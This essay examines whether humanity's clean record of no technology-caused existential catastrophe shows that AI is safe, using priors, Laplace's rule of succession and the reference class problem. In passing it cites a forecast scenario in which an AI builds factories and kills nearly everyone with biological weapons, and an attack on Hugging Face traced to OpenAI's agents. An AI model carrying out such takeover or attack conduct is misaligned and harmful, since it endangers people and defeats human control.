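# Does the absence of past technological catastrophes show that a new technology is safe?

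## What is the argument from a clean record?

The argument from a clean record is an inference about how dangerous a new technology is likely to be. Humanity has invented a great many things and none of them has destroyed it, so the next invention probably will not either. In current debates the next invention is usually artificial intelligence, and in its plainest form the argument then runs:

1. Computer science has never caused an existential catastrophe.
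2. AI is computer science.
3. Therefore AI probably will not cause an existential catastrophe.

The first premise can cover just computer science or all of technology, and most people who use the argument prefer the broader version. Both versions rest on a clean record, meaning that a given set of past cases includes no existential catastrophe.

### The premises and the word "probably"

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For a driver, the equivalent is a crash that kills her or leaves her in a permanent coma, rather than one that causes only damage an insurer can pay for. The definition therefore includes some futures in which people survive. *AI Reference Classes* (Groff, 2023) counted permanent disempowerment as existential, which made a large difference because its estimates from past cases were much higher for AI systems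 controlling the resources that humans now control than for AI systems killing everyone.

On this definition the first premise is true, and hardly anyone disputes it. But it is weaker than it may sound, because a record can be free of existential catastrophes and still full of ordinary disasters. Arkoudas, in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, points out that errors in conventional software have done far more damage than AI has. He means this as an objection to regulating AI more heavily than other software, but it also shows that computer science has a "clean" record only in the sense that the plentiful harm it has done was not existential.

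The second premise is true as a description of how people make AI. But the argument works only if AI also resembles the rest of computer science in the respects that bear on catastrophe. Someone who has only ever kept house cats can truthfully say that none of their cats has killed anyone and that a tiger is a cat, but it doesn't follow that a tiger is safe. Most of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether AI differs from the rest of computer science in those respects, which the premise as worded doesn't address.

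Even if AI resembles its predecessors, the conclusion could still be false, because the argument is inductive. In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion. If every car in the garage is red and this car is in the garage, then this car is red. An inductive argument goes from observed cases to an unobserved one, and true premises make its conclusion probable at best. For example, if a car started every morning this winter, it will probably start tomorrow. That inference is reasonable, but learning that someone left the headlights on overnight would undermine it, even though the car did start every morning.

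The conclusion that a catastrophe will "probably" not happen is also weaker than it seems. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) took issue with the blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. Those odds are alarming, but even at one in three, extinction probably will not happen. Alexander could therefore accept the conclusion, at least about extinction, without changing his mind. The same is true of a forecast of 10% within a decade, which is roughly the lower bound given by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, according to the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). To count against forecasts like these, the clean record has to support a probability far below one half.

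### How an insurer would get a number

Car insurers use past records to estimate risk. Suppose a 19-year-old asks for a quote. The insurer does not know how she drives, so it looks up other drivers under 21 and finds that 10% crashed within a year (an invented figure). Drivers under 21 are the reference class, the set of past cases the insurer uses to estimate the chance of a crash in a new case. The 10% is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in the reference class. It is also the insurer's prior for this driver, the probability it holds before considering a given piece of evidence.

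Then some evidence arrives. A recording box in her car shows a lot of hard braking in the first month. Suppose that 60% of the young drivers who go on to crash brake like this, and 20% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that she will crash, and the ratio is 60/20, or 3. To update, the insurer multiplies the prior odds by the ratio:

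$$\frac{10}{90} \times 3 = \frac{30}{90}$$

These are odds of 1 to 3, so her chance of a crash has gone from 10% to 25%.

In the argument about AI, the reference class is computer science, or all of technology. No existential catastrophe has occurred in that class so far, so the prior probability of one from AI is supposed to be low. The record would supply a starting point, and evidence about AI itself, such as how it behaves in tests, could then raise or lower the estimate through likelihood ratios. The comparison with an insurer makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the insurer's estimate rests on thousands of crashes and there are no past existential catastrophes to count.

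### Three arguments that people run together

People who say that history is against the AI pessimists may have any of three arguments in mind. The outcome argument, which is the one with numbered premises, is that past technologies caused no existential catastrophe, so the new one probably will not either. Each past technology counts as one case, judged by whether it ended humanity or wrecked its future.

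The warning argument counts warnings instead. Past warnings about new technologies were mostly wrong, so the present warning probably is too. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, is a clear recent case. After the First World War, with its extensive use of chemical weapons, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization; the next war came, and the armies hardly used chemical weapons. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war, and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Mueller goes on to the fears about Japan, China and international terrorism, which suggests that his reference class is really warnings of doom in general, with technological ones as a part of it. (The investor Marc Andreessen and the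 AI researcher Yann LeCun have also compared fears about AI to past panics.)

Mueller also complains that the AI pessimists have made themselves hard to refute. If they give a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and humanity survives, they can claim to have been 90% right. He has a point. Survival has a probability of 90% if the risk is 10%, and 100% if there is no risk, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 and surviving the decade should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. But the same arithmetic applies to past warnings. Morgenthau was wrong because he treated disaster as certain, whereas someone who gave it a 10% chance in 1950 was not wrong merely because it didn't happen.

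The third argument is that people have always expected a new world, whether a paradise or a ruin, that it has never come, and that the expectation of superintelligent AI looks like one more belief of this kind. People were already disputing in 2010 whether it belongs with the others. This argument covers many more beliefs than the other two, because it includes hopes as well as fears and most of its cases have nothing to do with technology. A sect waiting for the millennium, for example, is a case for this argument but not for the other two. Popular fear of ruin by technology seems to have begun late in this history. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) dates the first such fear to the years right after the First World War.

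The three arguments count different things, so any one of their premises could be false while the other two are true. If an industrial chemical that nobody had worried about had permanently crippled humanity in 1950, the outcome record would no longer be clean. The old warnings, which were about other things, would still be mostly wrong, and no predicted transformation of the world would have happened. If most past warnings had turned out to be right, like those about asbestos and leaded petrol, the warning argument would fail, but technology would still never have caused an existential catastrophe. The third premise is arguably false already, since someone in 1780 who expected machines to remake daily life would have been correct, but the Industrial Revolution did not make the other two premises false.

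### Who uses the outcome argument, and what they conclude

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sorted the arguments against worrying about AI by the mistake they saw in each. One is that no catastrophe of the feared magnitude has happened yet, but they considered the past a shaky basis for predicting the future of AI. They also distinguished denialists, who dismiss the danger, from sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. People who appeal to the record in 2026 belong to both groups, and most of them combine this argument with others.

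The political commentator Richard Hanania wrote *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (2026) after an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that OpenAI traced to its own agents. He agreed that there were reasons for concern but argued that people were underselling the case for optimism. One of his reasons was that, historically, groundbreaking inventions have practically always brought risks, and those risks have usually shown up quickly. Cars, airplanes, railroads, guns and nuclear weapons all killed people as soon as they came into use.

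This observation about timing is more interesting than the bare count of zero. It suggests that a technology already in wide use without much loss of life is probably not among the very dangerous ones. In an interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss, the AI researcher Rohin Shah made the related argument that AI systems are likely to fail in ways short of extinction before they fail in ways that cause it, and that people will presumably learn from the smaller failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how a future system might fail. Nuclear weapons, which are on Hanania's own list, also complicate the inference. They killed people at once, but the thing people fear most from them, a full-scale nuclear war, has not happened in eighty years. Early deaths may therefore show that a technology is dangerous without showing how bad its worst case is, and the worst case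 is what matters for an existential catastrophe.

Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* uses the argument more plainly. It goes through nine fears, from Socrates on writing to the internet and social media, and finds little reason to think that AI will be the exception, though it allows that this time could be different and treats the matter as a bet on history. The nine cases include failed or exaggerated warnings about rather small things, such as the disfiguring "bicycle face" of the 1890s and the worry that Kodak owners would invade people's privacy. The article also notes that photography "did not end civilization", which is a fact about outcomes, but nobody it lists had said that photography would. By mixing the argument from failed warnings with the argument from a clean record, it gives the impression that people predicted the end of the world nine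 times and were wrong every time.

Flat denial is rarer, but the software entrepreneur Stephen Messer comes close to it. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) answers the question of whether this is the end of humanity with a no, "not unless we decide we want it". His historical evidence, however, is about employment. He argues that every earlier technological revolution created more jobs than it destroyed, after a delay, and that the car industry came to employ more Americans than the horse economy had. Even if he is right about all of this, a record of job creation doesn't show that those technologies were safe, because it would look the same if one of them had nearly killed everybody.

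One can also leave the size of the risk open and argue that those who warn of it carry the burden of proof. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this case against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expected a book with that title to be full of evidence, but found vague theoretical arguments with parables and analogies. They do not derive the burden from the clean record, but the record is an obvious basis for it, and the insurer's arithmetic can be used to calculate its size. If the record justified a prior of 1 in 1,000, raising the probability to 10% would mean moving the odds from 1:999 to 1:9, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111. With a prior of 1 in 100, a ratio of 11 would be enough. A low prior therefore makes it reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who warn, and the lower the prior, the stronger the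 evidence they need.

At least one person has made the inference and then taken it back. QOSHE's *How A Techno-Optimist Became A Grave Skeptic* (2026) describes how its writer used to reason that railways, bicycles and electricity had all arrived amid exaggerated fears, that the fears had faded, and that AI would likely turn out "ultimately manageable" in the same way. The Covid years unsettled that confidence. The writer's trust that the history of earlier technologies carried over to AI had weakened, although the history itself had not changed. That trust is needed to get from the second premise to the conclusion.

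### Why the argument appeals to people

The argument from a clean record rests on things that happened, while the opposing case mostly cannot, so the argument's popularity should not be put down to complacency. In the scenario that Pinker quotes from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote, an AI system spends about three months covering the prairies with factories, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. To judge how likely that is, a reader needs views on what such a system would want, what it could hide from its makers and how fast it could build. Nobody can check those views, because nobody has built such a system. Someone who reasons from the record does not need a theory of how it would behave.

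Critics of the pessimists often make this argument. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that discussions of the AI threat had lost touch with the history of technology and other "sources of knowledge outside the theater of the imagination". Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told much the same story to explain why he regards extinction forecasts as "prophecies". According to the L.A. Times, he thinks each forecast depends on critical assumptions that nobody can test. His own doubts come from a study of how nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering might lead to extinction. He and his colleagues concluded that anyone attempting it would face significant constraints, though they could not rule it out. For a reader who finds the theoretical arguments for and against doom about equally persuasive, it seems fair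 to ask which style of reasoning would have given better predictions about every earlier invention.

People who worry about a new technology can have this advantage too. Groff worked from classes of past cases. Most of the classes did not support a probability of doom above one half, but he thought that together they made "a non-speculative case for concern".

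## How much can a record of zero catastrophes prove?

An insurer that records 10 crashes among 100 young drivers can estimate a rate of 0.1 crashes per driver. The same calculation for existential catastrophes gives a risk of zero however short the record is, so it would have given computing a risk of zero after one day of use. A usable method has to give a lower estimate for a longer record while keeping the estimate above zero.

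Suppose, for example, that computing has gone 80 years without an existential catastrophe, and we want to know the chance of one in the next 50.

### What 80 safe years make unlikely

We can assess a record of zero catastrophes by assuming a level of risk and calculating how likely that record would be. If every year carries the same risk $p$ of catastrophe, the chance of $n$ safe years in a row is $(1-p)^n$.

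| Risk per year | Chance of 80 safe years | Risk over the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 45% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.5% |

If computing had carried a 10% annual risk of catastrophe, its chance of 80 safe years would have been about 1 in 4,600, so a risk that high is practically ruled out. But the record can hardly be used to distinguish an annual risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. Eighty safe years would be likely at either level, and almost as likely at the higher one (a likelihood ratio of 0.93), although the higher risk is about ten times the lower over the next 50 years. Mueller complained about forecasts like a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, which works out at roughly 1% a year. If computing had carried that risk from the start, its chance of 80 safe years would have been close to 50%.

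To turn this into an upper bound, one picks a level of surprise and solves for the risk. At a level of 1%, the equation is $(1-p)^n = 0.01$, and so

$$p = 1 - 0.01^{1/n}$$

For 80 years without a catastrophe, this formula gives an upper bound of 5.6% a year. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023), a set of reference classes for AI, applies the formula to a count of threatening inventions. The bound means that if the risk were 5.6% a year, there would have been a 1% chance of getting through all 80 years without a catastrophe. It doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that the true risk is below 5.6%. The bound is also very loose, because a risk of 5.6% a year compounds to a 94% chance of at least one catastrophe over 50 years. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 46,000 years without a catastrophe.

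Engineers reason this way about devices that have never failed in a test. According to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), the method is well established in mechanical and electrical engineering, and a simple version assumes that every run has the same probability of failure. Engineers have some control over whether that assumption holds, because they can run the same device under the same conditions as often as they like.

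### The rule of succession

An upper bound shows which risks would make the record surprising, but it does not give a probability of catastrophe. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which describes how plausible each value of $p$ from 0 to 1 was before the record came in. The uniform prior treats all values alike, so it gives a 30% probability that the risk is between 20% and 50%.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* uses billiard balls to derive a formula from a uniform prior, and the same method works here. One ball rolls across a table, and its distance from the left cushion, as a share of the table's width, represents the unknown risk. Another ball then rolls for each year. If it stops to the left of the first ball, that year has a catastrophe; otherwise the year is safe. The closer the first ball is to the left cushion, the less likely a catastrophe is in any given year.

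For $n$ years to be safe, the first ball has to be the leftmost of $n+1$ balls. Each ball is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance is $1/(n+1)$. For $n+m$ years to be safe it has to be the leftmost of $n+m+1$ balls, with a chance of $1/(n+m+1)$. Dividing the second chance by the first gives the chance that the next $m$ years are safe, given that the last $n$ were:

$$P(\text{next } m \text{ safe} \mid n \text{ safe}) = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

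The same result comes from calculus, because the average of $(1-p)^n$ over all values of $p$ is $\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = 1/(n+1)$.

When $m$ is 1, this is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace stated in words in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). After $n$ safe trials, the chance of catastrophe on the next one is $1/(n+2)$. For computing, with $n = 80$ safe years, the chance of catastrophe in the next year is 1/82, or 1.2%. The chance of no catastrophe over the next 50 years is 81/131, so the risk over that period is 38%.

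The formula also applies to a finite number of cases, so it does not depend on a constant risk that continues forever. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces this version to the philosopher C. D. Broad, who published it in 1918, and to two Swiss mathematicians who had found it in 1799. An urn holds $N$ balls, black and white in unknown proportions, and every possible number of black balls is equally likely. If the first $n$ draws are all black, the chance that the whole urn is black is $(n+1)/(N+1)$. Setting $N = n+m$ gives the earlier formula. Broad's contemporaries found this discouraging because it means that a record provides little evidence about a future much longer than the record.

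A 38% risk from ordinary computing looks absurd, and it comes from starting with a uniform prior, which makes disaster nearly certain over a long enough period. By the billiard-ball argument, someone who held that prior 80 years ago would have given computing a 1 in 81 chance of reaching the present without destroying humanity. That person is much less worried now, but still puts the risk at 38%.

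### Two other priors

The Jeffreys prior, which has its name from the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight near the two ends of the range. Its density is

$$\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

It gives a probability of about 6% to risks below 1 in 100, where the uniform prior gives 1%. After $n$ safe trials, the chance of failure on the next one is $1/(2n+2)$, which is 1/162 for computing, or about half the figure from the rule of succession. To find the risk over 50 years, one multiplies together the chances of getting through each year, adding one safe year to the record each time:

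$$\frac{161}{162} \times \frac{163}{164} \times \cdots \times \frac{259}{260} \approx 0.78$$

That leaves a risk of about 22%.

Neither prior allows for the possibility that the risk is exactly zero. Under the uniform prior, however long the record, the probability of avoiding a catastrophe falls towards zero as the future period gets longer. Zabell calculates that 5,000 years of daily sunrises would give only a 56% chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years. In 1919 Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch pointed out that a prior avoids this problem if it gives positive probability to the endpoints themselves, which are risks of exactly 0 and 1.

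A zero-weighted prior of this kind puts half its weight on a risk of exactly zero and spreads the other half uniformly. If the risk is zero, 80 safe years are certain. If it is not, they have a chance of 1/81. The likelihood ratio is therefore 81, in line with the general result of $n+1$ in Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*. The odds that the risk is zero go from 1:1 to 81:1, and the chance that it is not zero is now 1/82. Only in that case is there anything to fear from the next 50 years, so the overall risk is

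$$\frac{1}{82} \times \frac{50}{131} \approx 0.5\%$$

| Prior | Risk next year | Risk over 50 years | Chance of 80 safe years, as seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.2% | 38% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 22% | 6% |
| Half on zero, half uniform | 0.015% | 0.5% | 51% |

All three rows use the same 80 years.

### Why the prior does so much of the work

The insurer's choice of prior would hardly matter. With 10 crashes among 100 drivers, the uniform prior puts the chance that the next driver crashes at 10.8%, and the Jeffreys prior puts it at 10.4%. The zero-weighted prior also gives 10.8%, because a single crash rules out zero risk and leaves only the uniform half. The crashes bring every estimate close to 10%. A record with no failures has nothing to rule out risks near zero, and small risks all fit it about equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

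People who certify machines regularly have to estimate the probability of events that nobody has yet observed. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) describes such estimates as highly sensitive to the prior and recommends using partial knowledge to compute a range of answers. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) deals with several components failing at once. When some counts were zero, the uniform and Jeffreys priors gave answers so far apart that the paper called the variation "somewhat alarming". Freitas-Groff says his own extinction estimates also depend heavily on the prior, because nobody has ever observed a human extinction.

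So it matters what could justify each prior. The usual argument for the uniform prior is that someone who knows nothing about the risk has no reason to favour one value over another. Zabell calls this the rule's Achilles' heel. Ignorance about a probability does not settle which quantity the prior should be uniform over, since a prior that is uniform over probabilities is not uniform over odds. A reader of *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* raised this point in the discussion and noted that the Jeffreys prior is meant to give the same result on any scale. That mathematical advantage has nothing to do with how dangerous technologies tend to be.

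The essay itself objects on more practical grounds. A uniform prior gives the interval from 0 to 0.0001 the same probability as the interval from 0.3456 to 0.3457, although it is easy to think of processes that rarely succeed and hard to think of a reason for the other interval. Both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior also put the chance of catastrophe on the very first trial at one half. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that this would have implied a 50% chance of nuclear war within a year in 1950, just after a second country had acquired nuclear weapons, and a 50% chance that the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, would fall down in its first year. Freitas-Groff expects his Jeffreys figures for extinction to be too high for the same reason.

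As a remedy, *Limitations* proposes replacing $1/(N+2)$, where $N$ is the number of safe years, with $1/(N+M+2)$. One chooses $M$ so that the first-year risk looks reasonable given similar cases or common sense. For nuclear war, the paper suggests starting at about 1 in 50, perhaps based on how often the two most powerful countries have gone to all-out war. With $M = 50$, the annual risk after 73 safe years is 1 in 125 rather than 1 in 75.

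To apply this change to computing, suppose a first-year risk of 1 in 1,000 seemed reasonable, so that $M$ is 998. The estimated risk over the next 50 years would have been 4.8% before computing began, and it is 4.4% after 80 safe years. The low figure comes almost entirely from the initial judgement that computing was fairly safe, since the 80 years of evidence barely changed it. The record determines most of the estimate only when $N$ is much larger than $M$.

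The remaining option is the zero-weighted prior, which gives some probability to the risk being exactly zero. Zabell defends it by arguing that leaving out that possibility isn't neutral, because it means being certain that the risk is above zero. For many technologies, that certainty would be unreasonable. It is hard to imagine how bicycles could end humanity, for example, and it isn't reckless to give that no probability at all. The case is less clear for computing, which includes the systems used to detect nuclear attacks.

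Costa objects that the size of the lump is arbitrary and that no data can reveal it. The objection has some force here, because the risk over 50 years is 3.8% with a tenth of the weight on zero and 21% with a hundredth. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) accepts priors that let a modest run of successes certify a product, provided the priors express an honest opinion, but warns that an adversary can challenge them. A manufacturer may sincerely think it likely that her product cannot fail, but the regulator has no particular reason to agree.

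Another weakness of the 0.5% is that it comes from comparing zero risk only with the uniform prior, under which 80 safe years were very unlikely. The record barely favors zero risk over a more sensible alternative. If we start with even odds between no risk and a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the record raises the probability of no risk only from 50% to 52%. The risk over the next 50 years is then 2.3%, compared with 2.4% without the record.

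Someone who distrusts all of these priors can still learn something from the record. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An expert states a partial belief, for instance 90% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, and the method finds the prior that fits this belief and gives the highest risk. If the belief is about the annual risk from computing, the worst-case chance of a catastrophe in the next 50 years is about 6.7%, down from 14% before the 80 safe years. The safe years remove most of the danger that came from the expert's 10% doubt that the risk is that low. They cannot supply the 90% confidence, which has to come from knowledge of the machines.

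### What counts as a trial?

So far each year has counted as one trial, but exposure, the number of opportunities for catastrophe, can be measured in other units. A defender of computing might prefer days. Eighty years contain more than 29,000 safe days, so by the rule of succession the risk tomorrow is only about 1 in 29,000. But the next 50 years also contain about 18,000 days, and under the uniform prior the estimated risk over that whole period is almost the same in days as in years.

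| Unit | Safe units so far | Risk in the next unit | Risk over the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decade | 8 | 10% | 36% |
| Year | 80 | 1.2% | 38.2% |
| Month | 960 | 0.1% | 38.4% |
| Day | 29,220 | 0.003% | 38.5% |

Smaller units lower the risk per unit, but over a fixed future the risk actually creeps up. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show the same effect with a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial and puts the risk for the next decade at 1/3. Her assistant treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. With $N$ slices, the chance of another quiet decade is

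$$\frac{N+1}{2N+1}$$

which approaches one half as $N$ grows. The seismologists have the same data but different priors. Before looking at any records, the one who counts in decades gives a quiet decade a chance of 1/2, and the one who counts in years gives it 1/11.

Sevilla and Erdil consider it absurd that the answer should depend on the slicing. For a record with no events they recommend the value reached with infinitely thin slices. After a safe period of length $T$, the chance of a further safe period of length $t$ is

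$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

For computing, the chance of no catastrophe is 80/130, so the risk of one is 38.5%. They warn that the rule still assumes one imaginary event, which makes it a poor guide where there was good reason to expect a long wait before the first real one.

With the zero-weighted prior, by contrast, the result depends on the unit of time. If one divides the 80 years into days instead of years and puts a uniform prior on the daily risk, the alternative to zero becomes even more far-fetched, and the record counts even more heavily against it. The estimated risk over 50 years drops from 0.5% to about 0.001%, although only the unit has changed. Anyone who uses this prior therefore has to defend the choice of unit as well as the weight on zero.

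Slicing the same 80 years more finely is a small change compared with counting something else. All the following figures use the uniform prior:

- If computing as a whole is one trial, there has been one safe trial, and the chance that the next technology of its kind ends in catastrophe is 1/3.
- If the trials are calendar years, the risk next year is 1.2%.
- If exposure is the amount of computing done, and that amount doubles every year, the risk next year is about 50%.

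The last figure follows from use doubling every year. If use was 1 unit in the past year, it was a half the year before, a quarter the year before that, and so on, for a total of nearly 2 units. Use in the coming year will be 2 units, about as much as in all previous years combined, so $T/(T+t)$ is about one half.

These numbers show how much the framing alone can change the answer when the record and the prior stay the same. They are not estimates of the danger from computing. The best unit is one where each instance carries about the same risk. Computing use is a reasonable measure if catastrophe would come from a rare accident in running a program. But if it would come from discovering how to build a particular machine, it makes more sense to count inventions, because a billion more runs of a payroll program would add nothing to the exposure.

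The starting date raises a similar problem. *Limitations* counts years from when the event first becomes seriously possible, so for nuclear war it excludes the years before two countries had the weapons. If the danger people fear from computing began only with systems of the last three years, then $N$ is 3, not 80, and the rule of succession puts the risk next year at 1 in 5. Where no date stands out, *Limitations* advises trying several and averaging the results.

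### Exchangeability

All these formulas rest on one assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability. A series of trials is exchangeable for someone who considers every ordering of the same outcomes equally probable. Over ten years, for example, a single catastrophe in the third year must be as probable as a single catastrophe in the tenth. The English logician W. E. Johnson stated the assumption in 1924. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti then proved that anyone who regards an endless series of trials as exchangeable must reason as if each trial had the same unknown risk, with some prior over its value. Assuming that order doesn't matter is therefore equivalent to assuming the constant $p$ of the earlier formulas.

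De Finetti's proof is sometimes presented as a solution to the philosophical problem of why the past should be any guide to the future, and Zabell admires it as one. The proof shows that if a person judges past and future trials to be exchangeable, consistency requires her to expect the future frequencies to resemble the past ones. She needs other grounds for judging them exchangeable. In the argument about AI, that judgement depends on whether AI resembles the rest of computer science, which no calculation from the record can settle. Laplace recognised this limit. He wrote that if one changes the coin at every throw, the past sheds no light on the future and it would be absurd to take account of it. The same is at least partly true of a technology that becomes more capable every year.

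Even when trials are exchangeable, a longer safe record does not always mean that the next trial is safer. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, exactly one of them black, and someone draws balls without putting any back. Every order is equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But the risk of drawing the black ball rises from 1 in 100 on the first draw to 1 in 20 after 80 safe draws. A safe draw can lower the estimated risk of the next one only if it is evidence that the urn holds fewer black balls than feared, and here the number is already known.

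Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took history to be 5,000 years old, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. In his next sentence he said that the number was "incomparably greater" for a person who understands what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing can at present stop it. Later writers who mocked him for the calculation have usually missed this qualification. The calculation was for somebody who knew only that the sun had risen on all those days. Richard Price, who published the first such calculation in 1764 from the papers of his friend Thomas Bayes, had likewise imagined a person newly brought into the world, with "a previous total ignorance of nature".

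Nobody is in that position with computing. The logician Augustus De Morgan, who popularised Laplace's methods in England, called the probabilities from the rule "merely minima which may be augmented by other sources of knowledge". That is fair for the sunrise, where other knowledge is reassuring, but other knowledge can also lower a probability. An engineer who finds a deep crack in a bridge that has stood for 80 years has good reason to think it less safe than its record suggests.

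## Which past cases should a new technology be compared with?

Estimating a new technology's risk from past cases requires first deciding which cases to count. Insurers face the same kind of decision. A 19-year-old who wants a quote is a driver under 21, but she also lives in a small town, owns an old car and has never had a speeding ticket, and the crash rates for those groups differ. This is the reference class problem: one case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and it is unclear which to use.

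The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn pointed out that any single thing has an indefinite number of properties and so could be put in an indefinite number of classes. He asked how likely it was that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. Englishmen of fifty survive at a different rate from consumptives, and John Smith belongs to both groups. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, named this the reference class problem. It was especially serious for both men because they were frequentists, who hold that a probability is a frequency in some class. On that view, John Smith has no single probability of survival, only a separate one for each class he belongs to.

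It is tempting to conclude that frequentism is wrong and move on. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this does not help, because versions of all the main rival interpretations have the same problem. With AI as the example, it looks like this:

- On the classical interpretation, which Laplace used, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. Somebody has to decide what the cases are. If they are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the probability of catastrophe is 1/2. If they are "extinction", "permanent disempowerment" and "neither", it is 2/3.
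- On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim. "AI is a kind of software" and "AI is an attempt to build something cleverer than people" can both be true, and they support different numbers.
- On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, as a coin-tossing machine tends to produce heads half the time. The launch of an AI system is an instance of many set-ups at once.
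- On the subjectivist interpretation, a probability is a person's degree of belief. If her beliefs ought to follow known frequencies, she needs to know which ones.

Some accounts of probability avoid the reference class problem. A subjectivist can hold that any degree of belief is acceptable as long as a person's beliefs are consistent with one another. That person then doesn't have to base her estimate on any particular class of past cases, but the view also gives no grounds for criticizing someone who puts the chance of AI ending humanity at 0.001% or someone who puts it at 99%, if each is consistent. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories of probability because they leave it unclear why anyone should be guided by a probability.

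Hájek thought that half of the problem could be dissolved. If every probability is conditional on something, then the probability of catastrophe given that a technology belongs to computer science can differ from the probability given that it is cleverer than its makers, without contradiction. But he conceded that the other half remains, because people still have to know which probability to act on. This is the half that matters when judging a new technology by the absence of past catastrophes.

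### Three remedies

Reichenbach's remedy was to use the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics. For the young driver, that might be women under 21 in small towns, if the insurer has a few hundred of them. Narrowing the class makes its members more like her but leaves fewer of them. Roth and Tolbert (2025) note in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that a class of people identical to the driver in every way would be empty.

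The possible comparison classes for AI, from broadest to narrowest, are all technologies, computing, machine learning, and machines that can outthink people at nearly everything. The last class has few members or none. Nothing in any of these classes has ended humanity, so the frequency is zero in all of them, and the choice of class changes only the number of cases behind that figure. The broad classes contain many cases, but most have little to do with AI, and the more relevant narrow classes contain hardly any. No class therefore satisfies Reichenbach's rule, which requires both closeness and good statistics.

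The rule also fails when neither of two classes contains the other. Roth and Tolbert discuss a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, as did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout there. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% based on all spectators, 10% based on the Scouts, and 33% based on the Canadians. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, considers cases like this one, where there is good data for two classes but none for their overlap. Many philosophers agree with Reichenbach that the two inferences then defeat each other, but Thorn disputes this.

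A second remedy is to combine the classes. One commenter on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a blog post by taw, recommended taking the intersection of the rival classes, and another suggested multiplying together the likelihood ratios from each. In Alfred's case, the odds that he paid start at 1 to 99. Scouts have odds of 9 to 1, so being a Scout multiplies the starting odds by 891. Canadians have odds of 2 to 1, so being Canadian multiplies them by 198. Applying both factors gives odds of 1,782 to 1, far higher than either group's odds alone.

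That answer is right, but only by luck. Nine payers were Scouts and two were Canadians, but only ten people paid, so at least one payer was both. Alfred is the only person who is both, so he must have paid. In general, the multiplication works only if the two facts are independent among payers and also among non-payers. Otherwise it counts some of the evidence twice, and the commenter who proposed it said that one would have to discount for the overlap. Working out the discount requires data on people in both classes, and the lack of such data caused the problem in the first place. The same problem arises with AI if one class is software and the other is creatures cleverer than those already in charge, because AI is the only thing in both.

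The third remedy, proposed by legal theorists, is to compare a case with all the cases that share its relevant features, where a feature is relevant if the outcome varies with it. When valuing a house, for example, the number of bathrooms is relevant but the owner's eye colour is not. The test works for houses because their prices vary. No technology has ended humanity, so there is no such variation in the record of existential catastrophe, and the test would count every feature of a technology as irrelevant. People can study which features go with smaller harms, or reason about which ones ought to matter, but both approaches rely on a theory of how catastrophes happen.

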